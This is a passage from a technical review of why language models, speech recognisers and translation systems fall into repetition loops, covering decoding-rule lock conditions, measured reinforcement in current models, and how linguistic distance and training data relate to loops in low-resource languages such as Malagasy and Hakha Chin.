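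Li and colleagues argue that their account also covers the earlier accounts. Joining all high-inflow pairs, which make up 31% of the words in Wikitext-103, lowered the share of repeated bigrams in the output from 47.1% to 41.9%. Joining only the pairs that repeated within a text, 8% of the words, lowered it almost as much, to 43.6%. Joining an equal number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%.

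A similar test of another training method gave a less clear result. The method penalises every word that has already appeared in the text, and it cut repeated bigrams to 12.5%. Restricting the penalty to repeated words gave 17.5%, and applying it to a random selection of the same size gave 23.0%. Even the random selection removed about half of the repetition, so penalising repeated words cannot be the only reason the method works.

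The other explanation is that attention heads in the trained network, called induction heads, keep the loop going. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and raises the probability of whatever came next. If the text contains "the South Crater is located" and has just reached "the South Crater is" again, the head promotes "located". This is useful for names and set phrases, but in a loop each repetition gives the head another place to copy from.

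The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which induction heads come to dominate the output at the expense of other heads. Certain neurons in later layers then amplify the copying signal. The survey also describes a second kind of repetition that needs no earlier copies in the text. It emerges very early in training, when attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. A single mechanism may therefore not explain every loop.

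The two explanations are compatible, since a network could learn its copying circuits from repetitive data. The hiding experiment fits both, because it keeps the network from being trained to do what an induction head does. The explanations differ in how much they attribute to the data. If repetition in the training text were the whole explanation, models trained on the same text should behave alike.

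### What a comparison of 17 models shows

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared existing models. The census gives a model two random tokens, appends its most probable next token, discards all but the latest two tokens, and continues in the same way. It runs this from 96 starting pairs per model and records how many runs end with the model repeating a single token. A model counts as a "funnel" if at least 30% of runs end this way and at least 30% of all runs end on the same token.

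Eight of the 17 models, from seven model families, were funnels. The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of transformers that the same laboratory trained on The Pile, a public text collection. Runs ended on a self-repeating token 43% of the time in Pythia-160M but only 5% of the time in GPT-Neo-125M, which is similar in size. Neither family changed class with size. The rate stayed between 37% and 80% in Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and it never exceeded 5% in GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion.

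Training data and size together therefore do not determine whether a model has this kind of loop. Vera Zúñiga does not identify what does, and differences in tokenizers, training schedules or data order could all matter. The data may determine which endpoint text tends to reach, with the network determining whether it stays there. The most common endpoint was a line break in six of the seven models in these two families. The largest GPT-Neo reached a line break in 59% of runs, more often than Pythia-160M, but almost never stayed there.

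The census also tests Fu and colleagues' theory. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison, the usual endpoint ranked in the top tenth of tokens by inflow, but common tokens tend to have high inflow anyway. The endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model when compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. This agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that high-inflow pairs matter mainly when they repeat.

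A test of less repetitive training data was inconclusive. Pythia-410M exists in two versions, one trained on a copy of The Pile with most duplicate documents removed, and both were funnels, at 46% and 43%. However, the cleaned collection was smaller, so the second model was trained on it for about one and a half passes, which restored some of the repetition that the cleaning had removed.

The census did not change any model's training, so it cannot refute Li and colleagues' experiments. It also provides little evidence about self-reinforcement, because a window of two tokens excludes almost all earlier copies. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, runs ending on a self-repeating token vanished in four of six models, and a nine-token prompt could change a model's class. A model outside the funnel class can still loop. Because the rule is fixed and the number of token pairs is limited,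 every run must eventually return to a pair it has already visited, and it then repeats the same cycle. The classes differ mainly in whether runs end in loops of one token or in longer cycles.

### The probability that a loop survives

Researchers can calculate the exact probability that a loop continues, whatever makes it continue. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) starts from the fact that the text inside a loop is predictable, because the repeated phrase and the position within it determine each token. Researchers can therefore write out the copies themselves, run the model over them once, and read off the probability of the loop's next token at every step.

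Let the phrase have L tokens, and let q₁ to q_L be the probabilities that the decoder writes each of them in a given copy. The probability of completing that copy is

Q = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

and the probability that the loop survives m more copies is the product of their Q values:

P(survives m more copies) = Q₁ · Q₂ · … · Qₘ

If a loop repeats an 8-token phrase and each token has probability 0.95, the loop continues for ten more copies, or 80 tokens, with probability 0.95⁸⁰, about 1.7%. If each token has probability 0.999, the figure is 0.999⁸⁰, about 92%. Self-reinforcement produces this kind of small rise in per-token probability, which makes the loop much more likely to continue.

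If the probability of completing another copy never exceeds some value Q below 1, the expected number of further copies is at most Q/(1 − Q), which is about 2 for the first loop and about 124 for the second. If the chance of escape instead shrinks quickly enough with each copy, the loop has a positive probability of never ending, even though escape remains possible at every step.

These calculations use the probabilities after the decoding rule has been applied. Sampling from the model's full distribution, which Chen and Wang call pure sampling, leaves every token some chance, but top-p sampling does not. If its threshold is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, the sampler keeps only that token, a situation Chen and Wang call a lock.

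They prove that, for any threshold above one half, top-p locks a position exactly when the probability of the loop's token reaches the threshold. The threshold must be above one half to guarantee that a token reaching it is the most likely one. At a threshold of 0.4, a loop token with probability 0.45 would be excluded if another token had probability 0.5. Under top-p 0.9, both loops in the example above are certain to continue, since their token probabilities, 0.95 and 0.999, exceed 0.9.

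Under top-p sampling, a loop can still end if just one of its tokens has a probability below p. Suppose a loop repeats eight tokens, seven with probability 0.999 and one with probability 0.85, whose closest rival has probability 0.06. With p = 0.9, top-p keeps both candidates at the weaker position and rescales the loop's token to 0.85/0.91, or 0.934. At the other seven positions it keeps only the loop's token. The chance that the loop continues for ten more copies is then 0.934¹⁰, or about 51%, compared with about 18% under pure sampling.

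Other decoding rules lock a position under different conditions. Greedy decoding does so as soon as the loop's token is the most probable one, even if its probability is only 0.4. Min-p sampling drops every token below a set fraction of the top probability. With the fraction at 0.1, it locks a position when the loop's token is more than ten times as probable as any other token.

A low temperature can make locking easier if the software applies it before top-p. With a temperature of 0.7 followed by a top-p of 0.9, any loop token with an initial probability of at least 0.823 locks, because top-p then removes every alternative. If the software applies the temperature after top-p, the threshold stays at 0.9. Some penalties on repeated tokens can make other tokens available again, provided that the penalties keep growing as the loop continues.

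### Reinforcement curves in current models

Chen and Wang then measured how quickly real models reach these thresholds. They tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 150 English sentences, 150 Chinese sentences and 22 hand-written items such as lines of dialogue and code, each repeated up to 200 times. They plotted the results as log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), because probabilities near 1 are hard to tell apart.

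The curves climbed steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, rose slowly. After 200 copies, the typical token's log-odds ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. At 6, the model would choose a different token about once in 400 tries, and at 18, about once in 66 million. These results extend the 2022 findings to much newer models and twice as many copies.

In all eleven models, the typical token's probability was above the top-p threshold after a single copy. But a phrase locks completely only when all its tokens are above the threshold, and the least probable one can take many more copies to get there. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies for half of the sentences to lock completely.

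Chen and Wang also took 150 of these phrases per model and checked which remained locked throughout the last ten copies. None did under pure sampling in any model, but between 71% and 100% did under top-p 0.9. The last column of the table shows the average probability, also under top-p 0.9, that a loop with three copies already written would continue to the end of the test.

| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, min-p 0.1 | Locked, temperature 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Survival from third copy, top-p 0.9 |
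|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 88% | 91% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 85% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.1% |
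| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 99% | 100% | 47% |

The first and last columns of figures differ because the high lock rates describe phrases that the researchers had already repeated many times. For Gemma-2-9B, 95% of these phrases ended up locked, but a loop with only three copies had about one chance in 800 of locking, so most loops in this model would end well before that point. In Qwen3-8B, a third copy was usually enough to make the loop last.

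The last column probably understates the danger in practice. Most of the phrases came from Wikipedia, while a real loop consists of text the model generated. Xu and colleagues found that likely sentences reinforce themselves more strongly, so a model's own phrases should be harder to escape.

A loop can use up the whole output limit without a lock. In a separate test, Chen and Wang asked models for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the sampler its developers recommend, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 outputs. When they kept the temperature at 0.6 but removed the top-p and top-k cutoffs, so that nothing could lock, 53 outputs still looped to the limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 54 with the cutoffs and 40 without them. With pure sampling at temperature 1, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen3-4B and 0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

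For these two models, temperature mattered more than truncation. Pure sampling helps some models more than others because their chances of escaping a loop differ. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving the loop during one more copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B but 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a loop will nearly always continue until it reaches a limit of a few thousand tokens.

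### What carries over to speech and translation

These curves and lock rates all come from text-only models, but the survival formula and lock criteria apply unchanged to speech recognisers such as Whisper and to translation models. The encoded audio or source sentence stays the same while the decoder writes, so the next token's probability inside a loop still depends only on known quantities.

A loop can run to the output limit even if the model would eventually have left it. In the masking experiment, Whisper's output was limited to 440 tokens, enough for 55 copies of an eight-token phrase. If each token had a 0.999 probability of continuing the loop, a loop that began at the first token would reach that limit about 64% of the time under pure sampling. The experiment used greedy decoding, which would have made reaching the limit certain if the loop's next token was always the most probable.

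Self-reinforcement can also make a loop look reliable when software judges a transcript by its token probabilities. According to *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), Whisper starts with a beam search over five candidates and switches to sampling at rising temperatures if the result seems unreliable. One measure it uses is the average log-probability of the tokens. A long loop raises that average because each copy is more probable than the last. Whisper therefore needs a separate measure to detect repetition, the compression ratio, which is high when text contains many copies.

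The size of the reinforcement effect does not carry over so easily, because the sound can favor a different word from the loop's next one. Each word's score is its probability given the text multiplied by its fit to the sound. As an invented example, suppose that after several copies the text alone gives the loop's next word a probability of 0.99 and the word actually spoken 0.005. If the sound is 100 times as probable under the spoken word, the relative scores are 0.99 for the loop and 0.5 for the spoken word, so greedy decoding continues the loop. Before any repetition, the probabilities might have been 0.20 and 0.02, and the same sound would have given scores of 0.20 and 2, enough to choose the right word. A loop that starts in a noisy passage could therefore outlast the noise.

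Comparisons between tasks suggest that an input usually reduces repetition. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, 59% of words in open-ended writing under greedy decoding had also appeared shortly before, compared with 9% in German-English translation. Under pure sampling, the shares were 12% and 8%, so greedy decoding added little repetition in translation. The translations were also shorter, which left less room for loops, so the source text may not account for the whole difference.

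A text model's strong tendency to copy does not necessarily produce loops once the model has audio to follow. Text-only Qwen3-1.7B locked into repeating 99% of the test phrases, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recogniser from the same family, hardly looped in the masking experiment of *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. The first test starts with a phrase that is already repeating, and the second counts loops that arise on their own. Together, the results are consistent with a decoder that would readily continue a loop but rarely starts one.

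The role of copying circuits in speech models is less certain. Induction heads work through self-attention, but Glazer and colleagues stopped most of Whisper's loops by changing cross-attention, while changing self-attention had no measurable effect. Several self-attention layers might share the copying, so that when one is changed the others continue it. Or the loops might depend mainly on what the decoder receives from the audio. Measuring a speech recogniser's reinforcement curve with clear audio and with masked audio would help to distinguish these possibilities.

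## Linguistic distance and loops in speech recognition

Even an undamaged recording can give the decoder weak evidence if the training data hardly covered the speaker's language or accent. Linguistic distance measures how much two languages differ in descent, structure, sounds or vocabulary. If loops became more common as this distance grew, developers could predict which languages a recogniser will fail on before collecting any test recordings. Several studies relate distance to recognition errors in general, but few count loops, and none of the sources used here plots the loop rate against distance.

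### How researchers measure distance

The oldest measure of linguistic distance is descent, by which two languages are close if they share a recent ancestor. Close relatives can still differ in structure. Florian, Amol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, worked with five languages from a Kenyan speech collection. Three of them, Kalenjin, Dholuo and Maasai, are Nilotic, but Maasai puts the verb first in the sentence while the other two put it between subject and object. Kikuyu is from a different family, Bantu, but like the Nilotic languages it uses tone to distinguish words and builds long words from many parts.

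Typological measures compare structure directly. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) lists features such as word order and sound inventory for a large number of languages. URIEL, a database built from sources of this kind, describes each language as a vector with one entry per feature. A common distance between two such vectors u and v is the cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

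For features coded as 0 or 1, the distance is 0 when the two languages have the same features and 1 when they share none. The distance depends on which features are included. For example, two invented languages can be compared on four yes-or-no features: tone, a vowel like the French u, verb before object, and prepositions. If language A has the values 1, 0, 1, 1 and language B has 0, 1, 1, 1, their distance is 0.33 on all four features, 1 on the two sound features alone, and 0 on the two word-order features alone.

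In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) measured linguistic distance with a ready-made score from 0 (identical) to 100 (unrelated). They note that the field has no standard measure, and that the URIEL and WALS databases cover more features but leave researchers to decide which to use and how to combine them.

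Researchers can also compute the distance between languages from language data. Florian and colleagues compared transcripts in three ways. One counted shared strings of three to five characters, and another compared the mean and spread of sentence vectors from a language model. Both grouped languages of the same family together. The third compared only the mean sentence vector and rated almost all the languages as similar, which suggests that speakers had discussed similar subjects. Florian and colleagues also tried to compare the sounds, but pitch and vocal resonance were too unstable across the two collections to use.

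Linguistic distance can also be measured from the recogniser's internal vectors. Cheng and colleagues averaged the vectors for native English speakers at each layer of a model and measured how far every other recording lay from that average. In Whisper, this internal distance correlated with the published language distance from the early-to-middle layers onwards. But the vectors depend on the model's training as well as on the language, so a large internal distance may result from poor training coverage.

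### Why distance is hard to separate from other causes

The amount of training data is the most obvious confound. Suchardt, El-Shazli and Cassotti (2025), in *Towards Language-Agnostic STIPA*, tested Whisper large-v2 on seven languages from its training data. They converted its transcripts into phonetic symbols and calculated the phone error rate, which is the WER formula applied to single speech sounds. The rate was 3.8% for Finnish, 7.4% for Hungarian, 8.0% for Japanese and 9.1% for Polish. Polish had the highest rate of these four, although it is the only one related to English. Only Tamil (27.9%) and Maltese (47.4%) had much higher rates. Suchardt and colleagues single out both as having little training data, about 130 hours for Tamil and 1.3 for Maltese.

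Script matters too. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of speech in which people describe pictures in 19 African languages. On its Amharic clips, Whisper large-v3 wrote in the wrong script, such as Arabic, 51% of the time. After fine-tuning (further training) on Amharic recordings, the model stopped using the wrong script, but 56% of its transcripts now contained broken characters, because Whisper's tokens can split a single Ethiopic letter in two. Its WER was still 93%. Two other models fine-tuned on the same collection reached 41% (Gemma 3n, a small language model that accepts audio) and 48% (MMS, a CTC model from Meta).

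The type of recording can raise or lower the error for the same language and model. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) compared spontaneous speech from the WAXAL collection with read speech. Omnilingual-7B, a recogniser that Meta built for more than 1,600 languages, had a WER of 35% on spontaneous Lingala and 12% on read Lingala. Its WER on Luganda was lower for spontaneous speech (32%) than for read speech (42%).

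The language label is another confound. Whisper's decoder starts from a token that names the language, which the operator sets or the model predicts. Diack and colleagues let Whisper large-v3 predict the label, while Olufemi and colleagues set it. The WERs below are for WAXAL clips in the four languages for which Whisper has a label.

| Language | Model guesses the label | Operator sets the label |
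|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 152% | 117% |
| Lingala | 103% | 78% |
| Malagasy | 134% | 101% |
| Shona | 121% | 111% |

The two teams also differed slightly in how they cleaned the text and selected clips, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large compared with many effects that researchers attribute to linguistic distance.

### Distance as a predictor of recognition error

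Cheng and colleagues used only English speech, which avoided the problems of script and language label. They measured the distance between English and each speaker's first language, so the speech varied mainly in accent. They ran four recognisers (two sizes of Whisper, and Nvidia's Parakeet and Canary) on six speech collections. For each recogniser and collection, they fitted a straight line relating distance to the average error of each first-language group.

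In five of the six collections, errors generally rose with distance. Across all the fits, distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation. The link was clearest in the Speech Accent Archive and weaker in a set of spontaneous conversations, with background noise and overlapping voices, and in a collection that includes medical speech. Cheng and colleagues then combined the collections in a model that gave each one its own baseline:

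log(expected WER) = β₀ + β₁ × distance + (adjustment for the collection)

For Whisper-small, β₁ was 0.41, so the expected WER rises by about half for each unit of distance. The unit must be close to the full range of distances, because a rise of half for each point on a 100-point scale would soon give impossible error rates. By this estimate, if speakers whose languages are closest to English have a WER of 8%, those whose languages are furthest away would have about 12%.

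The exception was Fair-Speech, the collection of prompted sentences also used in the masking experiment, where errors fell as distance rose in all four models. All its speakers were recruited in the United States, and many of those with a first language other than English may sound much like native English speakers. Cheng and colleagues asked four listeners to sort 100 clips by whether the speaker's first language was English. The listeners were right 59% of the time on average, and only two did better than guessing. A speaker's first language is therefore an unreliable guide to how unfamiliar their speech will be to the model.

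In *Understanding Multilingual ASR Systems*, Gonzalez, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v2 and SeamlessM4T v2, a Meta model for speech recognition and translation, on read speech in 40 languages and related the WER to 168 WALS features. The average WER was 33% for Whisper and 25% for Seamless. Averages by language family ranged from 13% for Austronesian languages with Seamless to 55% for Dravidian languages with Whisper.

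The researchers then looked for linguistic features that predicted WER. For Whisper, 64% of the statistically significant features concerned sounds or the structure of words, while for Seamless, about half concerned word order and meaning. This suggests that the effect of a structural difference depends on the model. The evidence about particular features is weak because the study had four times as many features as languages, so some features will match the error rates by chance. The statistical models included language family but not hours of training data, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

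Word structure also affects WER, largely regardless of how accurately the model recognizes sounds. In Bantu languages, one word can contain the subject, tense and object of a sentence, and a single wrong sound makes the whole word count as an error. Diack and colleagues therefore also report character error rates.

These studies measured overall error and did not count loops. Average error can rise because of many small mistakes as well as loops, so the results do not show whether loops become more common with linguistic distance.

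### Relatedness as a predictor of transfer

If a model handles languages better when they resemble those in its training data, training it on a close relative of a new language should help it with that language. Earlier studies of speech models disagree on whether it does. Florian and colleagues tested the idea on Kalenjin, a Nilotic language outside Whisper's training data. They fine-tuned copies of Whisper-small on 1, 10 or 70 hours of one of four other languages, and then on 1, 10 or 70 hours of Kalenjin. The table shows the WER on Kalenjin, averaged over the amounts of the other language.

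| First fine-tuned on | Same family as Kalenjin | No Kalenjin | 1 hour of Kalenjin | 10 hours | 70 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 122% | 81% | 76% | 63% |
| Dholuo | Yes | 122% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Maasai | Yes | 106% | 81% | 76% | 64% |
| Kikuyu | No | 110% | 80% | 76% | 63% |
| Somali | No | 121% | 82% | 76% | 63% |

Before any training on Kalenjin, the related language Maasai helped but Dholuo, also related, did not. The unrelated Kikuyu helped almost as much as Maasai. From one hour of Kalenjin training onwards, every difference between the groups was less than five percentage points, which Florian and colleagues had decided would have no practical importance.

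They found the same with a lighter fine-tuning method, with Dholuo as the target, with two related languages in succession, with a second collection, and with three other models. Training on related languages worked better than training on unrelated ones in only two of these settings, and only before the model had any data from the target language. In one of the two, the target was Luganda, a Bantu language. Without Luganda data, the WER was 94% after training on its relative Soga, 119% with no extra training, and 160% after training on Acholi, which is Nilotic.

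Florian and colleagues attribute word error rates (WER) above 100% to models generating too much text, but they did not count loops. In all their experiments, the average WER was below 100% after one hour of transcribed speech in the target language. One hour of such speech seems to do more to prevent runaway output than many hours in a related language.

Olufemi and colleagues got a similar result with Omnilingual. For each of seven WAXAL languages, they fine-tuned the model on the other 18 and tested it on that language. WER averaged 83% for the three languages with close relatives among the other 18 (Lingala, Ewe and Tigrinya) and 85% for the four without. The model did worse on all seven than it had before fine-tuning. Omnilingual's original training had included all 19 languages, so this experiment mainly measures what the model forgot and provides little evidence about languages that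 are new to a model.

Suchardt and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-base to write phonetic symbols, using Mandarin speech, and tested it on single words and short phrases from 95 languages. Its output was too long, and it did no better on languages related to Mandarin. The phone error rate was 180% on three other varieties of Chinese and 175% on 85 languages unrelated to any of the study's training sets. The researchers suggest that the model wrote too much because its training clips averaged about nine seconds, while the test clips lasted about one second. Clip length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same model trained on Levantine Arabic clips of seven to eight seconds had an error rate of only 81% on the same test. Relatedness did help the Arabic-trained model, which had an error rate of 66% on other varieties of Arabic and 82% on unrelated languages.

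### Extreme outputs on unfamiliar languages

Suchardt and colleagues also ran Whisper without any fine-tuning, which provides the most direct comparison between familiar and unfamiliar languages. They tested Whisper-base and Whisper large-v2 on 100 clips from each of the seven languages in Whisper's training data, and on 100 clips from four languages that were absent or almost absent from it: Hakha Chin, Upper Sorbian, Luganda and Tatar. Whisper has no label for most of these four, so they used the label of a related language that is normally written in the Latin alphabet or that they expected to produce Latin-alphabet output.

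The researchers counted an output as extreme if its phone error rate exceeded 400%, or if a second score, which gives partial credit for similar sounds, exceeded 200%. To exceed either limit, an output must be more than twice as long as the correct transcript. They describe these outputs as repetition loops, although a long output that does not repeat could also meet the definition.

| Language | Label used | Clips | Extreme outputs, Whisper-base | Extreme outputs, Whisper large-v2 |
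|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese, Polish | Own | 500 | 3 | 0 |
| Tamil | Own | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Maltese | Own | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Upper Sorbian | Polish | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Luganda | Swahili | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Tatar | Turkish | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Hakha Chin | Tibetan | 25 | 0 | 7 |

For the two models combined, the loop rate was about 1% on the seven familiar languages and 6% on the four unfamiliar ones. This is the best available evidence that loops become more common as inputs move away from the training data, but it rests on 27 outputs, and their distribution does not support a simple link with linguistic distance.

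All seven of the large model's extreme outputs on unfamiliar languages came from the 25 Hakha Chin clips, a rate of 28%. It had none on the 75 clips in the other three languages. The small model had none on Hakha Chin and five on the other three languages. A difference of seven to zero on the same 25 clips is unlikely to be due to chance, but the large model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%. If Hakha Chin's distance from the training data were enough to cause loops, the small model should have looped on it too.

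The borrowed label may be part of the reason. The large model might respond more strongly to the instruction to write Tibetan, or it might have learned something from its Tibetan data that the small model did not. Suchardt and colleagues avoided the Burmese label because it often led to text in another script, but they did not report loop counts for Hakha Chin under different labels, which would help to settle the question.

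Results on the familiar languages suggest that a lack of training data may explain the extreme outputs. All six of the large model's extreme outputs in this group came from Maltese and Tamil, the two languages with the least training data. Maltese descends from Arabic and is also far from English, but the large model produced no extreme outputs on Finnish, Hungarian or Japanese, which are not related to English either.

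### Loops in 19 African languages

*WaxalNet* covers more languages and many more clips. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned several models separately on each of the 19 WAXAL languages, using 26 to 197 hours of training speech per language. Whisper has a label for only four of these languages. The Whisper models used greedy decoding, with no repetition penalty or other rule to discourage loops.

Native speakers then reviewed 40 transcripts per language from each of the three smaller models (Whisper-tiny, Whisper-small and a version of MMS). They found unbounded loops in 14 of the 19 languages, more often from Whisper-tiny. One Soga transcript begins correctly and then repeats "emiti" more than 100 times.

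The researchers also counted loops automatically in all 39,354 test clips. They defined a loop as a sequence of one to four words that occurs at least four times in a row in the output but not in the correct transcript. The last column gives the approximate number of clips that each rate implies.

| Fine-tuned model | Decoder | Clips with a loop | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | Autoregressive | 1.2% | 470 |
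| Whisper-small | Autoregressive | 0.6% | 240 |
| Omnilingual with a language-model decoder | Autoregressive | 0.01% | 4 |
| MMS and Omnilingual with CTC | CTC | Almost none | – |

The review found loops in 14 of the 19 languages, but a rough calculation suggests that this does not show a difference in loop rate between languages. Half of the reviewed transcripts came from the quarter with the highest error, where most loops should be. If every language had the same loop rate and all loops fell in that quarter, about 4.8% of Whisper-tiny's transcripts in that quarter and 2.4% of Whisper-small's would contain one. For each language, the chance of finding at least one loop in 20 such transcripts from each model would then be about 77%, which comes to between 14 and 15 of the 19 languages. The automatic rates are totals for all the languages, so they cannot show a difference either.

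Omnilingual's language-model decoder is autoregressive, yet it looped about 60 times less often than Whisper-small on the same clips. This may be because Omnilingual's original training included all 19 languages, but it also has a different encoder and, at 1.6 billion parameters, is almost seven times as large as Whisper-small. The result agrees with the masking experiment, where Qwen3-ASR, another autoregressive recogniser, hardly looped even on damaged audio.

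In a side experiment, Olufemi and colleagues also found a runaway failure that had more to do with the language label than with the language. They fine-tuned Whisper-small on Luganda without any language label, and on 124 of 638 test clips the model wrote English text more than three times as long as the correct transcript. Retraining it for fewer steps raised the number to 192, so too much training was not the cause. A model trained on the other 18 languages, also without a label, did not fail this way. They conclude that the Luganda model fell back on English because it could not identify the language. With a different training recipe, Whisper-small reached a WER of 25% on Luganda.

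### Malagasy and the choice of training recipe

The highest loop rate in these studies was for Malagasy, the language of Madagascar. Diack and colleagues grouped Whisper large-v3's transcripts of 2,290 Malagasy clips by type of failure, both before and after the model was fine-tuned.

| Main result | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.7% | 86.6% |
| Invented or wrong content | 76.8% | 0.9% |
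| Wrong script | 16.5% | 0% |
| Too short | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Other high error | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Acceptable | 0% | 0.6% |

Each transcript counts under only one heading, so the 1.7% probably understates how often the model repeated itself before fine-tuning. In one published example from that stage, the model writes an English sentence about having "the power to do good" and then starts the same sentence again. Fine-tuning still clearly made repetition far more common. The model learned to write Malagasy words and often began correctly, but then got stuck on fragments such as "ny" or single letters. The loops that Glazer and colleagues produced with an unfinished encoding also tended to begin with the right words.

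Malagasy is an Austronesian language whose relatives are spoken mainly in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and it has no relative among the other WAXAL languages. Results from other models make it unlikely that this distance causes the loops. Fine-tuned on the same collection, Gemma 3n reached a WER of 23% on Malagasy and MMS reached 33%. The strongest counterexample is the Whisper-small model that Olufemi and colleagues trained on the same number of Malagasy clips, 18,526. It reached 18.8%, its lowest error rate on any of the 19 languages.

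Olufemi and colleagues do not report a separate loop rate for Malagasy, but their totals set an upper limit. If every loop that Whisper-small produced in all 19 languages had been in Malagasy, at most about 12% of the Malagasy clips would have looped. The true rate is probably far lower, and even 12% is a small fraction of 86.6%.

Bad luck in a single training run does not explain the failure either. Diack and colleagues repeated the Malagasy fine-tuning nine times on a revised split of the data and report a mean WER of 105.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±20.9 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between runs. With nine runs and that standard deviation, no single result can lie more than about 73 points below the mean, so even the best run must have had a WER of at least 33%, much worse than the smaller Whisper model.

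The most likely cause is therefore the combination of this model with this training recipe. Whisper large-v3 has about six times as many parameters as Whisper-small. The two teams also used different learning rates, 0.00001 for the large model and 0.0001 for the small one, and different rules for how long to train. Neither team varied these settings one at a time. The recipe was not faulty in general, since it gave Whisper large-v3 a WER of 24% on Luganda and 27% on Oromo. Whisper has a language label for Malagasy but not for Luganda or Oromo, so the model failed on the nominally more familiar language.

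Results can also vary greatly between runs. Over six runs each on two other languages, Wolaytta and Sidama, Whisper large-v3 had mean WERs of 64% and 51%, with intervals of ±34 and ±18 points. For most languages the interval was under five points. Diack and colleagues did not count loops in these runs, but one would expect a wide spread if some runs produced a model that loops and others did not. Olufemi and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so the loop rates in *WaxalNet* could also change if the training were repeated.

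### What it would take to measure the effect of distance

The evidence suggests that autoregressive recognisers are more likely to loop on languages their training data barely covers, but the effect varies so much between models that linguistic distance alone is a poor predictor of looping. On the 500 Persian clips in *PARSA-Bench*, the share of outputs that looped ranged from 0% to 13.4%, depending on the model.

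A better test would run one unmodified model on many languages, using recordings of the same kind and length, and count loops with a fixed definition. It would then compare the loop rate with both linguistic distance and hours of training data. For languages that have no label in the model, it would repeat the test with different labels. It would need far more recordings than Suchardt and colleagues had for their unfamiliar languages. At a loop rate of 1%, a set of 25 clips has a 78% chance of containing no loops. To distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 2,300 clips for each language.

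## Loops in translation and in text written in low-resource languages

Whether translation systems and language models respond to unfamiliar input with loops or with unrelated text seems to depend more on the model and the language pair than on how unfamiliar the input is.

### Unfamiliar subject matter

Input can be unfamiliar because of its subject as well as its language. Translation researchers call a type of text, such as laws or film subtitles, a domain. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German-to-English model only on medical text and tested it on medical text and four other domains: software, the Koran, laws and subtitles. Its BLEU score was 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the other four. A second model trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 on those four, so their difficulty alone does not explain the first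 model's low scores. Unknown words do not fully explain them either, because the software, Koran and subtitle texts had similar shares of words missing from the medical training data (18% to 20%) but BLEU scores of 17.1, 1.1 and 3.4.

The main author then rated 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had produced them. Outside the medical domain, 84% were inadequate, including 35% that were hallucinations, which Müller and colleagues define as inadequate translations that are at least partly fluent. Inside the domain, only 1% to 2% had content unrelated to the source, and 2% were hallucinations. In one example, a German sentence advising someone to be subtle became a statement about kidney patients. An older statistical system, which assembled its translations from stored phrases, produced inadequate translations 57% of the time but hallucinations only 4% of the time.

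Most of the 35% must be detached hallucinations, because a rater would be unlikely to call a phrase repeated fifty times fluent. Loops are more likely to be among the other 49%, which were inadequate and not fluent, but the researchers did not sort these by type. The study is therefore good evidence that unfamiliar input weakens grounding, but it is little help in estimating how often the result is a loop.

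### Romanian and Nepali

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* reports that almost all hallucinations in translations from Romanian to English were fully detached from the source, while almost all of those from Nepali to English were repetitive. The data were a public set of 7,000 translations from each language, each scored from 1 to 100 by three people. A translation counted as a hallucination if at least two people gave it a score of 1. There were 237 hallucinations from Romanian (3.4%) and 30 from Nepali (0.4%). In a third set, of 3,415 German-to-English translations, 86 of the 294 hallucinations were repetitive.

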